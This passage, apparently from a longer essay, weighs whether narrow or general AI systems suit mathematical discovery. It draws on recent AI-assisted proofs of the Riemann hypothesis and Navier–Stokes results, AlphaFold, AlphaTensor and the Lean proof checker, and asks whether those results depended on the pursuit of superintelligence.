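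This drawback could be temporary. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told *Nature* that the Riemann proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. At least one follow-up to OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function appeared within days. Mathematicians also now know which statements are true, so none will spend a career trying to disprove them. But OpenAI also uses open problems to evaluate its models during development, and a firm that wants a quick measure of its model has no reason to wait until anybody understands the answer.

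Testing is often the slow step in the experimental sciences. A laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test gains little from a model that produces better ones, unless the model can also identify which ideas to drop. More technicians or equipment might help more. Mathematicians who use Lean mostly avoid this problem, because a computer can check their proofs at little cost.

### Which problems suit which system

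A narrow system is attractive when the task's format never changes, the training data already exists, and people will use the result many times. AlphaFold met all three conditions. Each new protein was another use of the same program, so the development cost was spread over more than 200 million structures.

Research mathematics is almost the opposite of protein structure prediction. A proof may need ideas from several fields, and nobody can say beforehand which ones. Each conjecture also needs proving only once, so a separate system for the Riemann hypothesis would have had no further use after November 20. Any narrow system worth building would have to cover much of mathematics, which would already make it fairly general.

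In matrix multiplication, a specialised system suits a search that can be set up as a fixed game, but an argument about matrices of every size needs more freedom. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or tables of numbers, by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a specialised system, turned the search for quicker methods into a game. For one simple kind of arithmetic, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables with 47 multiplications, where the best known method had used 49. AlphaTensor had to search one size of table at a time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a paper by OpenAI's general model that gives a bound of about *n*^(9/4), or *n*^2.25, for large tables of every size. The previous best exponent was about 2.37.

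A clear score to train on helped AlphaFold and AlphaProof, but it also helps general-purpose models, so it doesn't favour either narrow or general systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams raises the possibility that this ability is limited to abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. If so, a narrow wedding-planning system would not be easy to build either, because its developers would also lack a clear score to train it on.

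Specialised and general systems also work well together. Lean, a proof checker, is narrow software, and without it very few people would have believed a 17-million-line proof. Critics who want more specialised tools could reasonably ask AI firms to fund more such checkers in fields where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Whether the proofs needed the pursuit of superintelligence

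The models that produced these proofs were general, but that doesn't mean a firm had to pursue superintelligence to build those models. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the company found its first famous result of the year, on a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed, while evaluating an unreleased model. It had also decided not to concentrate on research mathematics, because it cared more about automating AI research. The proofs were therefore largely by-products of models that firms were developing anyway, and much of the same reasoning ability helps the coding agents that customers pay for.

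Alpöge and Buckmaster provide even better evidence. They made their breakthrough on August 15, more than two weeks before OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes agents. They had extensively used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent, which ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two experts with good general-purpose tools could make a great deal of progress on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years.

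However, OpenAI said it decided to try the Millennium problems because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model, and Anthropic's refutation also came from an unreleased model. A firm that wanted only to sell good products would probably still have built such models, since its coding customers would want them too, but it might have built them later or with less money from investors. The pursuit of superintelligence may therefore have brought the proofs forward by a year or two, which is worth very little money for theorems like these. The same head start could be worth a great deal if the models were finding cures, but those would still have to go through clinical trials.
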